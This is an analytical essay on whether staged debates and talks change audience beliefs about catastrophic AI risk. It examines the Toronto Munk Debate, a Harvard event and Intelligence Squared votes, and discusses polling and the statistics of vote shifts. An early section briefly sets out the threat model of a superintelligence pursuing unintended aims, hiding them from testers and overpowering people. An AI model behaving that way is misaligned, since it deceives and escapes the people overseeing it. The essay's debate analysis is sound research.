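# Do staged public debates shift audience beliefs about catastrophic AI risk?

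## What is being asked, and what kinds of event can answer it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the part of that risk in which humans go extinct or permanently lose the power to steer their own future. Experts disagree about how large these risks are, and some have debated them on stage in front of audiences that vote or fill in a survey before and after. It is hard to tell from AI events alone whether these debates change what audiences believe, because organisers have measured only a few, including a Munk Debate in Toronto and an event at Harvard University. Much of the evidence therefore comes from debates on other subjects, televised election debates, and surveys of citizens who study a question before they answer it.

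The core claim is roughly that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything, but nobody has a reliable way to make sure it would pursue the aims its makers intended. If it pursued other aims, people might be unable to stop it. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, one supporter of the claim points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist, have warned repeatedly of extinction. In 2025 the commentator joined them and more than 800 other prominent figures in calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that developers can build it safely.

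Doubters mostly grant that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous, but they question whether a very capable system would develop aims of its own, whether it would hide them from the people testing it, and whether it would gain the means to overpower billions of people who were correcting its faults in the meantime. Some add that the subject distracts from harm AI already does. Both camps accept that nobody can calculate the likelihood of such a catastrophe from past cases. They disagree about how far argument alone can support an estimate. In surveys, AI researchers' opinions range widely between the two camps.

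### Four things a listener may change

A person who leaves such an event "more worried" may have changed in several ways. One is the probability they give to catastrophe, which pollsters seldom ask for as a number. In YouGov's one-question poll *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), Britons had to say whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 60%.

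Agreement with a motion, the sentence that one side of a debate defends and the other attacks, is different because it depends on how listeners read the words as well as on what they think of the world. Two other attitudes are priority, meaning where listeners rank the problem among everything else that needs money and attention, and support for a policy, such as compulsory safety tests or a ban.

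Suppose Graham attends a debate on the motion "AI is an existential threat". He arrives thinking the chance of extinction from AI is about 5%, and he votes against the motion because he takes "threat" to mean something that will probably happen. He ranks the issue well below hospitals and housing and has no view on regulation. During the debate, a sceptic persuades him to lower his estimate to 2%. One of the worried speakers then says that no airline would fly a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, and Graham decides that 2% is high enough to count as a threat. He votes for the motion and now supports compulsory safety tests, but his priorities haven't changed. The organisers record that he moved to the worried side, even though his estimate of the risk fell by more than half.

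Real voters hold combinations of views that are nearly as odd. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so about 2% did both. "Don't care" is a little strong, since a voter who ranks AI third may still care about it. Still, the gap is wide enough that a debate could greatly change how likely voters think extinction is without changing how high they rank AI as an issue.

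### Where audiences start

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans and most Britons told pollsters they were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar majority from another survey.

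The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and the 27% in Jain's are closer than they look, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may be very concerned about it and still not call it likely. The polls were also taken on different dates. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week, so the September pollsters questioned people at an anxious time.

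How much of the public's worry about AI is new depends on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since, at 51%, 50%, and 52% again in June 2026. Quinnipiac likewise found little change between March and September in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in the later poll. Worry about AI causing human extinction has grown, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the newer figures. Liberal and conservative audiences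 would therefore have started a debate on AI risk with similar levels of concern in 2023, but liberal audiences would now start out more concerned.

People also differ over what they fear. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The core claim in staged expert debates mostly concerns the second danger, so many people in a typical audience arrive more worried about the first.

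The American public is already close to agreement on AI policy before any debate begins. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that the public would rather slow development than stop it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it described to them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

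British figures are similar and somewhat older. In December 2025 YouGov found 75% of UK adults concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned, with 20% unconcerned. The best-known British figures on superintelligence come from a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, which Perrigo (2025) publicised in TIME in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. In that poll, 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such measures, ran polling on these questions with YouGov. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 73% in favour of halting the quick development of superintelligence. YouGov's sampling is sound, but a campaign group that helps choose the questions can choose ones that draw agreement.

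An event meant to raise its audience's concern about AI or support for safety rules therefore has little room to do so. There is much more room to change how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much priority they give it, but debate audiences don't usually vote on either.

### The Oxford-style debate

In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes on a motion before and after hearing it argued, and the winner is the side whose share of the vote rises more. In *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*, Harris (2015) interviewed John Donvan, who moderated such debates for the American series Intelligence Squared U.S. Donvan says the organisers spend up to eight months finding a motion and people to argue it. They drop interesting topics that lack two clearly opposed sides, and they book two speakers for each side who are already publicly known for holding that view.

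At a debate in Manhattan, an audience of five or six hundred votes by keypad before the speeches, choosing for the motion, against it or undecided. The speakers then take timed turns without interruption, followed by a round in which they may interrupt each other and a closing round. The debate lasts an hour and three quarters in all, and the audience then votes again. The side with the larger net shift, the change in its share of the vote in percentage points, wins. A side that rises from 20% to 35% therefore beats one that rises from 60% to 62%, even though most of the audience still sides with its opponents.

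The keypads record only agreement with the motion, so its wording matters a great deal. Donvan regretted the motion "When it comes to politics, the Internet is closing our minds" because the debaters spent their time on what it meant.

Debaters who lose often tell Donvan that the other team stacked the audience. He answers that they faced a particular audience on a particular night and that the result would be different elsewhere, which concedes that the result depends on who attends. Self-selection is the bias that arises because people choose whether to attend or respond. People who attend a debate on AI risk probably know and care more about it than their neighbours do, and they may be easier or harder to move with a good argument. Self-selection can also produce a shift by itself. If 60 people in a hall of 100 vote for the motion and 40 against, and ten of the opponents leave before the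 second vote, support rises from 60% to 67% (60 of 90) even though nobody has changed their mind.

Another worry is the demand effect, in which people change their answers because of what they guess the organisers hope to hear. People who have just watched four speakers try to persuade them, and are then asked the same question again, may feel that changing their answer is polite or open-minded. Some voters also misreport their initial view deliberately. Harris told Donvan that she and her friends voted undecided at the start, whatever they thought, so that their final vote would count as a gain for the side they preferred, though she added that often they really were undecided. Donvan assumed that too few people did this to spoil the result, but he had no way of counting them.

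The usual remedy for at least some of this is a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys without attending the event. An audience surveyed on 8 September 2026 and again a week later would probably have grown more worried even without a debate, because of the news. If worry rose by eight points in the hall and by five in the control group, the debate accounts for about three. The comparison works best when a lottery decides who attends, because then the two groups differ only by chance. It does not remove demand effects, since only people who attended might adjust their answers to please the organisers. Oxford-style debates do not normally have a control group.

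### Election debates, talks and deliberative polls

In a televised election debate, candidates answer a moderator's questions in timed turns and reply to each other, but there is no motion. Broadcasters' pollsters often ask viewers the same night who won, without having measured their views beforehand. Academic researchers get better evidence by interviewing the same people in the days or weeks before and after the debate, usually about how they will vote and what they think of the candidates. They can then compare viewers with non-viewers, although non-viewers make a poor control group because people who choose to watch tend to follow politics more closely already. In laboratory studies, researchers create a proper control group by randomly assigning volunteers to watch the debate or something else, but the setting is unnatural and the volunteers are very often students.

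At a talk with a questioning moderator, the audience hears one main view. The speaker makes a case, the moderator raises the obvious objections, and the audience asks questions. Those attending are typically students, members of the host organisation or people who already follow the speaker, so self-selection is strong. Demand effects may also be strong, since everyone knows what the speaker wants them to conclude. But organisers who hand out a questionnaire at the door and again at the end can ask whatever they like, including a numerical probability of catastrophe, a ranking of AI risk against other problems, and views on particular laws. They can therefore detect when the views of a listener like Graham shift in different directions on different questions. Control groups are rare here too.

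Organisers of a deliberative poll draw people at random from the population, survey them, and invite them to spend a day or a weekend on the subject, often with pay. Participants read briefing material that advisers from the competing camps have checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups with a trained moderator, agree on questions, and put those questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original survey again. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling* page lists a column on one such exercise under the description "Part social science experiment, part education tool". These two purposes conflict somewhat, because participants get reading, conversation and experts together, and a researcher who finds a change of opinion cannot easily tell which of them caused it.

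The random draw greatly reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it, because some people decline the invitation. Many deliberative polls have a control group from the same population, whose members answer both surveys but don't attend the event. The questions are mostly about policies, along with what participants know and which considerations they find important. Of the four kinds of event, a deliberative poll is the best at showing what a cross-section of the public would think after studying a question. But few people will ever spend a weekend studying AI risk, and they are much more likely to encounter the argument in a debate clip on their phone.

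## What audiences at events on AI risk said before and after

### Toronto, June 2023

The best-known vote on AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The Munk Debates, a series run by a Canadian charity, debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter that spring had asked laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had written a popular guide to AI.

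Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short turn to reply, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Von Wendt (2023) gives a detailed account of the vote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He calls himself heavily biased towards the motion and had expected its supporters to win easily. In his summary, Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, so the audience heard two estimates at least ten million times apart. Mitchell refused to give a number but dismissed the idea as science fiction.

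Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as giving a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. The organisers also asked whether people were prepared to change their minds depending on the debate, and 92% said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. The figure may overstate how open the audience was, because saying yes committed people to nothing and few people who buy a ticket to a debate will admit to having a closed mind.

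The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The number who did so is unknown. The video shows a final result of 61% for the motion and 39% against, a six-point swing to the sceptics. But a reader of von Wendt's post later noticed that the organisers had updated their page to 64% and 36%, a three-point swing. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) still lists a three-point swing and the sceptics as the winners, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports a 4% gain for them.

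Rounding could explain the difference between three and four points. A fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but it becomes three if the organisers round each figure before subtracting. Rounding cannot explain the 61% figure. The video may have used an early count of the emails and the page a fuller one, though this is a guess. The organisers' later figure of 64% is still the better one to use.

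The audience also voted by a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage and found them almost evenly split, and Griffiths's remarks suggested that he couldn't see a clear majority in the rest of the hall either. If the hands were representative, the sceptics gained much more than three points. But the people behind the stage were only a small part of the audience, and some people may vote differently when their neighbours can see them.

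The motion won a clear majority in both official votes, but the sceptics won the debate. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The published totals can't establish that, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. One commenter on von Wendt's post, who moved against the overall trend, thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but ended up closer to Bengio's view, mostly because the sceptics "only made points I already knew and agreed with".

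It is also unclear what people who voted for the motion were agreeing to. The organisers listed deepfakes, mass propaganda and the growing power of technology companies in their description of the topic before mentioning the loss of control over AI. Someone worried mainly about propaganda could have voted for the motion without giving extinction much thought.

### Harvard, March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him on stage. The organisers asked the audience for a probability before and after the event. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the answers.

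Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better. Soares was the only advocate in the conversation, which he and Kestin describe as two-sided. Kestin raised the objections as a host would, for Soares to answer.

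Audience members answered anonymously on their phones. For the main question, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, choosing one of seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. They were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so someone who expected governments to step in could answer "60–80%" and still think the actual chance was much lower.

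About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. Despite the venue, only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and 64 came from outside academia.

Audience members were very worried before the event. Kestin and Soares calculate a mean estimate of 50.5%, treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. Except for the assumption about companies, their question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose mean answer was 16.2% and whose median was 5%. The added assumption and the progress in AI between the two surveys may each explain part of the gap. The audience was also an unusual group, since they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

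After the event the mean was 56.9%, a rise of a little over six points. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 gave the same answer as before. In their summary Kestin and Soares emphasise the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look much bigger than it was, because it is the middle answer and moved up a whole range once enough people crossed the 60% line. The mean is a better measure of how far the audience moved.

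At the end, the second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about the subject before that day. Kestin and Soares break down the changes by the answers:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
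| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All 89 | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The table leaves out one person, who had heard nothing about the subject. That person must have moved up, because 29 people did and the four groups account for only 28 of them.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Before the event, estimates did not clearly differ with familiarity. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

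Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, such as the one about language models. A simpler explanation for why so few of the well-informed changed their views at all is that they had already heard Soares's case and taken it into account. Two people are also too few to show that experts became less worried. The experts were self-described, and nobody checked their expertise. Since the question about earlier knowledge came at the end, some people may have judged what they knew before against what they had just learned.

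The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people who had known only a little about the subject gained the most confidence. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but hearing one skilled advocate for an hour could raise both a listener's estimate and their confidence in it whether or not the case was sound.

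A third question asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement could rise only slightly because it was already 93% before the event, and it reached 96% afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. In a July 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Unlike the question about top issues in Jain's poll, this one didn't require anyone to rank AI above something else.

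Kestin and Soares had no control group. This matters less than it would over a week, because news about AI could hardly have changed many minds in the hour or so between the surveys. But a comparison group that heard a talk on another subject could have shown how much answers drift when people face the same question twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the second set of estimates, and that anonymous answers reduce this pressure without removing it. The comparison also leaves out half of those who attended, including 40 people who answered only the first survey. Some of these 40 may have left early because they were unconvinced.

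The two events are weak evidence that people become more worried when they hear only the worried side and slightly less worried when they hear both. The audiences answered different questions nearly three years apart, and the voting at one event partly broke down.

### New York, March 2016

By far the largest shift at any of these events came in March 2016, seven years before the Toronto debate, on a much vaguer motion, "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". Intelligence Squared U.S., the series that John Donvan moderated, held the debate at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. AI was in the news that week, and Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* noted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had just taken a 2–0 lead over the champion Lee Sedol.

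Open to Debate, as the series is now called, publishes the transcript. Before the debate, 30% of the audience supported the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. Afterward, 59% supported it, 30% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Support rose by 29 points, so the side arguing against trust in AI won easily.

Very little of the debate was about catastrophe. Andrew Keen, a writer and internet entrepreneur who supported the motion, attacked the idea that people would be happy once machines had abolished work. He said no government would have the money or political will to support everyone who lost a job. His partner Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, accepted that the research was valuable but objected to the stories people told about it. He argued that engineers who call a machine intelligent cannot define or measure what they mean by the word, and that automatic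 translation depends on the work of millions of human translators who don't know that companies are using it. On the other side, the sociologist James Hughes promised a future of abundance and leisure, and Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius satellite radio, expected AI to replicate the human mind.

In his closing statement, Keen told the audience that they were voting only on AI's promise, not on AI itself or its potential. A listener could easily agree that the promises were false and conclude that AI would never be powerful enough to threaten anyone. According to an attendee whose account IEET published, Lanier mocked scenarios like those in the *Terminator* films, and both he and Keen said things that should have calmed people's fears. Some of those who switched to supporting the motion may well have left less worried about catastrophe than when they arrived.

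The reporter for VICE, who voted against the motion at the start, was among those who switched, and left no longer believing that AI would save the world "in any meaningful way". The reporter had lost faith in the benefits of AI, but this doesn't show whether their view of extinction risk changed. The woman in the next seat had voted undecided because she didn't know much about the subject, and she was asleep by the end.

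Some of the 29 points may be the result of confusion. Voters who distrusted AI had to vote *for* a motion beginning with "Don't", and before each vote Donvan, the moderator, warned the audience to be careful. The attendee remembered people being confused and thought some had opposed the motion at first because they believed they were voting against AI, then worked out the wording by the end. The attendee also suggested that people may have deliberately misreported their first vote, as Harris told Donvan she and her friends had done. However, the attendee had thought Hughes and Rothblatt were the better debaters, and Hughes directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Supporters of the losing side have an obvious reason to look for faults in the vote, but the moderator's warnings suggest that the wording was a real problem.

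Unlike the audience in the hall, online viewers voted against the motion, by 87 to 57 (60% to 40%), VICE reports. Only 144 people voted online, and they had chosen to watch, so their votes are no better a guide to public opinion than those cast in the hall.

### Other votes on AI

The Toronto and Harvard events are the only ones on catastrophic AI risk for which before-and-after figures are easy to find, though many other people have debated the subject in public. In November 2023 The Soho Forum (2023), a debating series in New York, held a debate on a two-part motion that AI threatens human survival and that government must act against the threat. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, argued for it against Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur. The forum's page on the debate gives no vote. A vote would have been hard to interpret, because a libertarian who feared extinction but distrusted government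 might have voted against the motion. The Soho Forum's *Past Events* also lists a January 2026 debate on whether AI will bring "enormous net benefits" to nearly everyone, again without a result.

No result is at hand, though one would be useful because the Soho Forum counts votes more carefully than most. Gene Epstein, who directs the forum, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that its app discards the votes of anyone who votes only once, so people who leave early cannot change the result. He regards winning margins under five points as dead heats, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates had margins that small. He wrote the note after the negative side won a debate on another subject by 2.43 points, having proposed on Substack that supporters game the vote.

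Other organisers have polled their audiences, but without asking the same question before and after. *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate* describes an event that a student society at University College London held for 60 or 70 people, about ten times the society's usual attendance. Partway through, one of the participants asked who thought AI was an existential risk, and about two-thirds of the students raised their hands, as far as the organiser could remember. That is close to the first vote in Toronto, but nobody repeated the question at the end. From conversations afterwards, the organiser thought the audience had been especially convinced by the danger of people using AI to make biological weapons. Quinnipiac's poll also found fear of what people might do with AI.

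At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, defended the claim that AI will probably drive humanity extinct. He debated a series of challengers, each of whom was replaced once half the audience had raised flags (Shapira, 2026). The flags showed when people had heard enough, but not whom they agreed with. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, since some people were probably objecting to his own replies.

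Debates on less alarming questions about AI have produced fuller records. The University of Luxembourg's *AI Café 2023* held five debates, and people in the room and online voted near the beginning and at the end. The university gives percentages but not the number of voters. On whether generative AI is an opportunity for education, 96% were in favour both times, which left little room for an increase. Support rose from 85% to 88% in the debate on medicine and from 74% to 80% in the debate on the arts. On whether AI is on the right track, support rose from 50% to 55% and opposition from 36% to 40% as abstentions fell.

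The debate on AI and ethics had the opposite effect. Support fell from 56% to 53%, opposition fell from 41% to 35%, and the share who abstained or were undecided rose from 3% to 12%.

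## How to read a before-and-after vote

At the start of the Toronto debate, two-thirds of the audience supported Bengio and Tegmark's side. This was a disadvantage under Oxford-style rules because they could gain votes only from the remaining third, while LeCun and Mitchell had twice as many people to win over. Some of the swing to the sceptics may therefore come from the starting split, and simple algebra gives a rough estimate of how much.

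### Two camps

Suppose everyone in a hall votes either for or against a motion. Let *p* be the share voting for it at the start, *a* the fraction of those supporters who switch to the other side, and *b* the fraction of opponents who come over. The new share for the motion is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term is the supporters who stayed and the second is the opponents who joined them. Now suppose the two teams are equally persuasive, in the sense that the same fraction *c* of each camp switches. Support for the motion then changes by

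*c*(1 − 2*p*)

If the same share of each camp switches sides, the net change in support for the motion is zero when the audience starts evenly split and negative when the motion starts with a majority. For example, if 80% start in favour and a tenth of each camp switches, eight people in every hundred stop supporting the motion and two start, so it loses six points even though neither team argued better.

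In Toronto *p* was 67%, so 1 − 2*p* is −0.34. The official three-point fall requires only about 9% of each camp to have switched, and the six-point fall announced in the video requires about 18%. Either could have happened if both sides were equally persuasive. The show of hands is harder to explain this way, because if the hall ended close to a tie, equal switching would require half of each camp to have changed sides, and a person's first vote would not have predicted their second. Either the show of hands was misleading or the sceptics were more persuasive that night.

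The official totals would be possible even if the sceptics had been less persuasive than Bengio and Tegmark. If Bengio and Tegmark had converted 20% of their opponents and lost 14% of their supporters, support for the motion would still have fallen from 67% to 64%.

Munk Debates claimed that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net shift, not the share of people who changed their answer in either direction. If the same share of each camp switched, about 9% of the audience changed sides, with 6% leaving the motion and 3% joining it. The totals alone are consistent with anything from 3% to 69% of the audience switching, though the upper figure is implausible.

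One commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* noted that 92% of the audience had said they could change their minds, and concluded that they largely hadn't. That may be true, but a small difference between the vote totals before and after the debate is poor evidence for it.

### Votes that never arrived

The same reader wondered whether such a small swing was within the margin of error, because people had to send their final votes by email. Nobody can calculate the margin without the number of emails, so the margins below are illustrative. They assume that 2,000 people voted at the start and that those who emailed were a random draw from them. They are 95% margins, so 19 out of 20 such draws would land within them.

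| Assumed email votes | Margin of error on the final 64% |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points |

On these assumptions, the organisers would have needed about 660 emails before a three-point swing stood out from chance.

But people who email a vote after a debate are unlikely to be a random sample of the audience. If nobody in Toronto changed their mind, but 40% of the sceptics and only 35% of the motion's supporters sent in a vote, the final count would be 64% in favour. If only 31% of supporters voted, it would be 61%. So a modest difference in enthusiasm between the camps could produce either of the published results, and a larger number of emails would not correct it. The Soho Forum discards the votes of anyone who votes only once, which would have removed this problem but leaves open what those people thought.

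### Adding the undecided

Most Oxford-style debates also let people vote undecided, which makes the totals even harder to interpret because people in each of the three starting groups can end up in any of the three final groups. A transition matrix is a table showing what fraction of each starting group ended up in each final group.

Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* gives a partial breakdown of how votes changed on the motion "Western Democracy is Threatening Suicide". Eight percent of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and another 8% switched the other way. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, so in total at least 38% of the audience changed their answer. The switches between the two sides cancelled out, and the side arguing for the motion won because it picked up most of the undecided voters.

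Intelligence Squared has recorded such individual movements since 2012, and Dylan O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* uses them to analyze 88 of the series' debates. His clearest example is the June 2018 debate on "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous", about whether universities should set aside places where students are protected from hurtful speech. In the official vote, according to Open to Debate's transcript, 57% supported the motion before the debate, 25% opposed it and 18% were undecided. Afterwards 56% supported it and 35% opposed it. The opponents won because they gained ten points while the supporters lost one.

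O'Connell's conversion rates look very different. The supporters of the motion won over 44% of their opponents and lost only 26% of their own camp to the other side. They also attracted more of the undecided, 39% against 33%. The rest of the matrix follows from the official totals, give or take some rounding:

| Vote before | For after | Against after | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (57% of audience) | 67% | 26% | 7% |
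| Against (25%) | 44% | 56% | about 0% |
| Undecided (18%) | 39% | 33% | 28% |

The supporters lost because they started as the larger camp, so the 26% of them who switched sides outnumbered the 44% of opponents who did. Of the whole audience, 15% moved from supporting the motion to opposing it and 4% from supporting to undecided, while 11% moved from opposing to supporting and 7% from undecided to supporting. In total, about 43% of the audience changed their answer, but support for the motion fell by one percentage point.

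O'Connell then tried a different rule for picking winners. Under his rule a side wins only if it converts a larger fraction of its opponents *and* a larger fraction of the undecided than the other side does. If each side leads on one count, nobody wins. In most debates this rule did not contradict the official one, but in six of the 88 it picked the opposite winner:

| Motion | For / against / undecided before | Change for | Change against | Official winner |
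|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous (2018) | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 | +10 | Against |
| Preserve Net Neutrality (2018) | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 | +8 | Against |
| Legalize Assisted Suicide (2014) | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 | +11 | Against |
| Break Up the Big Banks (2013) | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 | +20 | Against |
| Cutting the Pentagon's Budget Is a Gift to Our Enemies (2013) | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 | +8 | For |
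| The GOP Must Seize the Center or Die (2013) | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 | +14 | Against |

In all six, the official winner was the side that had started behind, as the two-camp formula would lead you to expect.

O'Connell also found that the side arguing for the motion won one of the seven debates where the motion started with at least 60% support. Three of its six defeats are in the table above. The pattern holds in the 11 debates where the motion started with 55% or more. Support for the motion changed less favourably in these than in the other debates, and a statistical test found that so large a difference would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. O'Connell warns against relying on this result because he chose the cut-off after looking at the data. Another reason for caution is that he found no such pattern when the opposing side began with a large majority.

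The economist Bryan Caplan makes this complaint more strongly in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, a post on his blog Bet On It. He had just won a debate on immigration under the official rule, but thought the rule deeply flawed because someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start "cannot lose". This is true only if no voters are undecided, since the popular side can win over more undecided voters than the unpopular side.

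The proportional rule is also flawed, because sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won under it. O'Connell suggests this is because a popular side has few opponents, so converting a handful of them counts as converting a large fraction. Another possibility is that positions are often popular because the arguments for them appeal to the kind of person who attends debates.

Researchers also have to choose what to divide by. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) estimates how far televised debates affect whether voters stay consistent in their choice. The estimated effect is 3.4% among people who would not have been consistent without the debate. From the same data, an estimated 0.8% of the people who were consistent after watching owed it to the debate. When the aim is to learn what audiences believe, rather than who deserves a prize,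 it is better to publish the whole matrix than to pick either rule.

### How far audiences usually move

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) analysed all 119 debates the series had held since 2006. He excluded undecided voters and calculated the motion's share of the remaining votes before and after each debate. On average, this share moved 10.3 percentage points towards the winning side. The largest swing was 46 points, for the motion "Men Are Finished".

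Audiences moved furthest on science and technology, where the median shift was 15.3 points, and least on politics, where it was 7.6. Drutman suggests that people arrive knowing less about scientific subjects and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. The New York debate on the promise of AI produced a shift of 24 points on his measure (from 42% to 66% of decided votes), which is large even for a debate on technology. The three-point shift in Toronto is small for any subject.

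Drutman counts each shift in the direction of whichever side won, so shifts in opposite directions never cancel. If support for the motion changes by +12, −10, +8 and −10 points in four debates, the average change is zero, but the average shift to the winner is ten. Swings that followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 13 points, would also give a figure of about ten by his method. His average therefore doesn't show that a debate on AI risk can be expected to move people by 10 or 15 points. A campaigner deciding whether to send a speaker doesn't know who will win, so the average over winners overstates what she can expect to gain. It may also understate how many people change their answers because, as Drutman notes, some audience members offset each other.

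Still, a few waverers can't explain swings of ten points. In a hypothetical audience of 550 voters, roughly the size of the Manhattan ones, the two camps start level and 30% of voters are undecided. The undecided voters choose a side by coin toss, and another 10% of the audience switches camps, with either direction equally likely. The average shift to the winner on Drutman's measure would then be only about one and a half points. Something more than chance therefore moved the Manhattan audiences, though it may not have been the arguments.

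Chance has more effect on who wins. In the same imaginary hall, the gap between the two sides' gains would exceed seven points by chance in one debate out of 20. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), a study of 108 Intelligence Squared transcripts, notes that the gap was under ten points in 30% of the debates, so some of those victories may have been luck. In a smaller hall, with 200 voters behaving the same way, the gap would exceed five points about 40% of the time. Epstein treats any gap under five points as a tie, and this result suggests that threshold is, if anything, too low.

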